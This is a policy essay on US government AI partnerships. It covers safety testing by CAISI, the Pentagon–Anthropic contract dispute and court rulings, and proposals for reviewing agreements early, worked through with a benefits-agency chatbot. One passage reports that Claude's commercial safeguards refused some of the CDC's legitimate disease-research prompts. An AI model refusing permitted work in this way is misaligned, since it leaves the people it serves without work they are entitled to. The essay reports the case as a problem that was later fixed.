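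The new agreements cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may hand over versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards. This lets testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. CAISI reported that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. This is a good argument for testing early, although CAISI is reporting on its own work.

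President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary framework for checking advanced models for national security risks. *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, reports that he had planned a stronger order two weeks earlier and scaled it back under industry pressure. The time allowed for examining a model before release fell from 90 days to 30. Thirty days may be enough for testers who have their tests ready, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

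A benefits office would learn very little from even a compulsory test of this kind. Suppose a model passes every national security test, and the office uses it to summarise claimants' files. One summary leaves out a hospital stay that explains why a claimant missed an appointment. A caseworker who reads only the summary stops the claimant's payments. If the office summarises 2,000 files a week and 1% of the summaries omit something important, caseworkers will see about 1,000 misleading summaries a year. Somebody who knows the benefit rules has to compare summaries with the files to find these errors.

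A model's safeguards can also be too strict for an agency's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The safeguards may have suited the general public, but they hindered the work of an agency that studies disease. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

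CAISI can test a model once for everybody. An agency could reasonably rely on CAISI's work on hacking if it sees the results and knows which version CAISI tested, but it would still have to review its own use of the model.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The agreements on military AI did not settle who decides what the military may use a company's model for, and this later caused a serious conflict. Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

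US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the department used the model.

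Those terms were in place when the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and when it signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

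On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

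The government's main argument is that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Officials worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in a later version. They also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The government's general point is strong because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights.

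Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. If that is right, limiting AI to "lawful" uses is a weak restriction, because Congress has not yet decided what the law should be. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

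Courts have ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the president's ban and the related measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection was that it couldn't trust the company. She set aside one of the department's two supply chain designations and noted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also blocked the government-wide ban, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

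The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the broader 2018 law on supply chain security doesn't require a bad motive. In his view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

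The two rulings are partly consistent about the technology. Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves. Any company that trains models can do the same, so this risk is a good reason to test updates and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to single out one company.

The designation that the Washington court upheld is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

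An earlier review could have revealed the disagreement before the military relied on Claude. If "all lawful uses" was essential, the department could have made it a condition in July 2025 and chosen among the companies that accepted it. The agreement could also have named who would decide on new uses, and set a notice period and a handover plan in case the two sides couldn't agree. None of this would have prevented Hegseth from changing his policy six months later, but the notice period and handover plan could have made it easier for the department to replace the supplier in an orderly way.

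Civilian agencies that rely on one company's model also need another way to do their work. A benefits office that used Claude to draft letters had no part in the argument about weapons, but the president's order covered it too.

### Five proposals for earlier review

People have proposed several ways to examine such partnerships before they start, though most of the proposals were written with other technologies in mind.

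Publishing the agreements is the simplest check and costs little, but it works only if the draft appears while officials can still change it. Privacy International drew up safeguards for surveillance partnerships between governments and companies, and suggests that they could also guide agreements on government AI. One safeguard is to make the documents behind a partnership public. Privacy International also wants contracts to protect personal data and let a government move to another supplier when the contract ends.

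The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, goes further. Its model law on police surveillance would require police to get the city council's approval, after a public hearing, before they acquire or borrow surveillance technology, even if it is free. Such a law would have covered Palantir's gift of predictive policing software to New Orleans. More than 20 US cities and counties have passed versions of it.

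Congress can't simply copy this, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A rule for federal AI partnerships could therefore require notice to a committee, but the committee could not block an agreement on its own. The 30-day notice for the largest defence prototypes works this way. Notice gives members time to ask questions and, if they have the votes, to withhold money.

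The most detailed proposal for independent assessment is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Before acquiring a system, agencies would assess it, plan how outside researchers could examine it, and tell the public. Canada's and the EU's assessments can both come after the purchase. Under the 2018 proposal, though, a company may not give researchers access to a product it hasn't yet sold.

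Releasing money in stages is an older idea from software projects. In *De-risking Custom Technology Projects* (2019), Robin Carnahan, Randy Hart and Waldo Jaquith of the GSA software team 18F recommended it to state budget officials, advising them to fund small teams and regularly check working software instead of paying for one huge project. The Pentagon did something similar, at least formally, when it committed about 1% of the maximum value of its OpenAI agreement at the start. But a small first payment only acts as a check if someone has to decide from the evidence whether to approve the next one.

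The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that laws creating government agencies should expire after five to ten years unless legislators renewed them. Many US states adopted "sunset" laws from 1976 onwards, but some later dropped or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. A shorter period would make sense for AI because the products change so quickly.

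No study seems to have compared AI partnerships with and without these checks. The case for them rests on reasoning and on experience with other technologies, so a government that adopts them should record how many agreements each check changes or stops.

### A free chatbot for a benefits agency

Suppose a company offers a US benefits agency its chatbot free for one year. The agency wants to use it to summarise claim files for caseworkers and later to answer claimants' questions. The table combines the five proposals into one process, with illustrative deadlines counted from the day the offer arrives.

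| Step | Who must act | By when | What would block the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the uses and set a standard for each | Chief AI Officer | Day 10 | No clear use, or no legal power to accept a free service |
| Publish the draft agreement | Contracting officer | Day 15 | No written price for the second year, or no limits on the company's use of claimants' data |
| Notify the responsible committees of Congress | Head of the agency | Day 15 | Only a law, such as a ban on spending |
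| Test the chatbot on the agency's own cases | A reviewer outside the benefits programme | Day 45 | Results below the standard set on day 10 |
| Sign for a first stage with 200 caseworkers | Contracting officer | Day 50 | Any earlier step unfinished |
| Decide whether to let claimants use it | Chief AI Officer, on the reviewer's advice | Month 6 | Too many serious errors in the first stage |
| Renew or end the agreement | Head of the agency | Month 11 | No published evaluation, in which case access ends after month 12 |

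The price for the second year matters because staff will have built their routines around the chatbot by then. If the agency has 8,000 employees and the company charges $20 per person per month, the "free" chatbot will cost:

8,000 × $20 × 12 = $1.92 million a year

A purchase of that size would normally get much more scrutiny than a gift, so the agency should review the offer as if it were buying at the later price.

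The reviewer could start with 300 questions that claimants have really asked and whose answers the agency has checked. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. When a test finds no errors in n cases, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the true error rate could still be:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 300 = 1%

If claimants ask 200,000 questions a year, a serious error rate of 1% would produce 2,000 seriously wrong answers. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the reviewer would need to see about 3,000 questions answered without a serious error. This is why the example begins with caseworkers, who can check a summary against the file, provided they have time. Starting with caseworkers also lets the agency collect more cases before claimants have to rely on the answers.

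If the chatbot's answers or summaries become a principal basis for decisions about benefits, OMB's rules for high-impact uses also apply, even though the agency paid nothing. The agency could do the impact assessment those rules require during the same 45 days and avoid a second round of paperwork.

### Delay, suppliers, secrecy and staff

The most common objection to early review is that it would cause delay. Daniel Castro, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted the idea of reviewing models but wanted it done within days or weeks. Both were discussing new model releases, but officials would make the same complaint about reviewing partnerships.

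Most partnerships don't need 50 days of review. If the benefits agency wanted the chatbot only for drafting internal emails, it could publish the agreement, check the data terms and sign after ten days. It would save the full review for high-impact uses. The agreement should list the permitted uses and require a new review before anyone adds another, so that an agency can't pass off a risky use as a minor one.

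A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval would let an agency get any system through by understaffing its reviewers, while automatic refusal would let a reviewer block a useful tool by doing nothing. A sensible compromise would let minor uses go ahead when time runs out and keep high-impact uses on hold, with the delay reported to the head of the agency. Carvao also wants Congress to set time limits for testing models, and to define which models and risks the tests cover, so that safety testing does not gradually become a general licensing system.

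Some companies may refuse to take part, and small ones would find extra reviews harder to afford than OpenAI or Google would. But in the benefits example, the agency and its reviewer carry out most of the review, and the company mainly has to provide access and clear terms. Unpredictable demands after signing may deter suppliers more than early reviews would. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but several technology industry associations also filed briefs supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case.

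Secrecy is a stronger objection for military and intelligence work, where publishing the details could help an adversary. The government could still publish the company's name, the maximum cost, the end date and the general rules on permitted uses, and give the rest to cleared members of Congress and their staff. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon comes from the press and the lawsuits. The two prohibitions in those terms were written in general language, so an official summary could have included them from the start without revealing any operation.

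The shortage of reviewers is probably the hardest problem. San Diego passed a surveillance law in 2022 and narrowed it in 2024, after city departments had found hundreds of technologies that needed review. The federal government could avoid some of this work by examining the shared parts of a deal once. If 24 large agencies each spent three weeks checking the same OneGov offer's data terms, security and later prices, they would use 72 weeks of staff time. GSA could do one three-week check and publish the result, leaving each agency to test its own use. Because GSA wants its offers to succeed, somebody outside GSA, such as its inspector general, should occasionally check its work.
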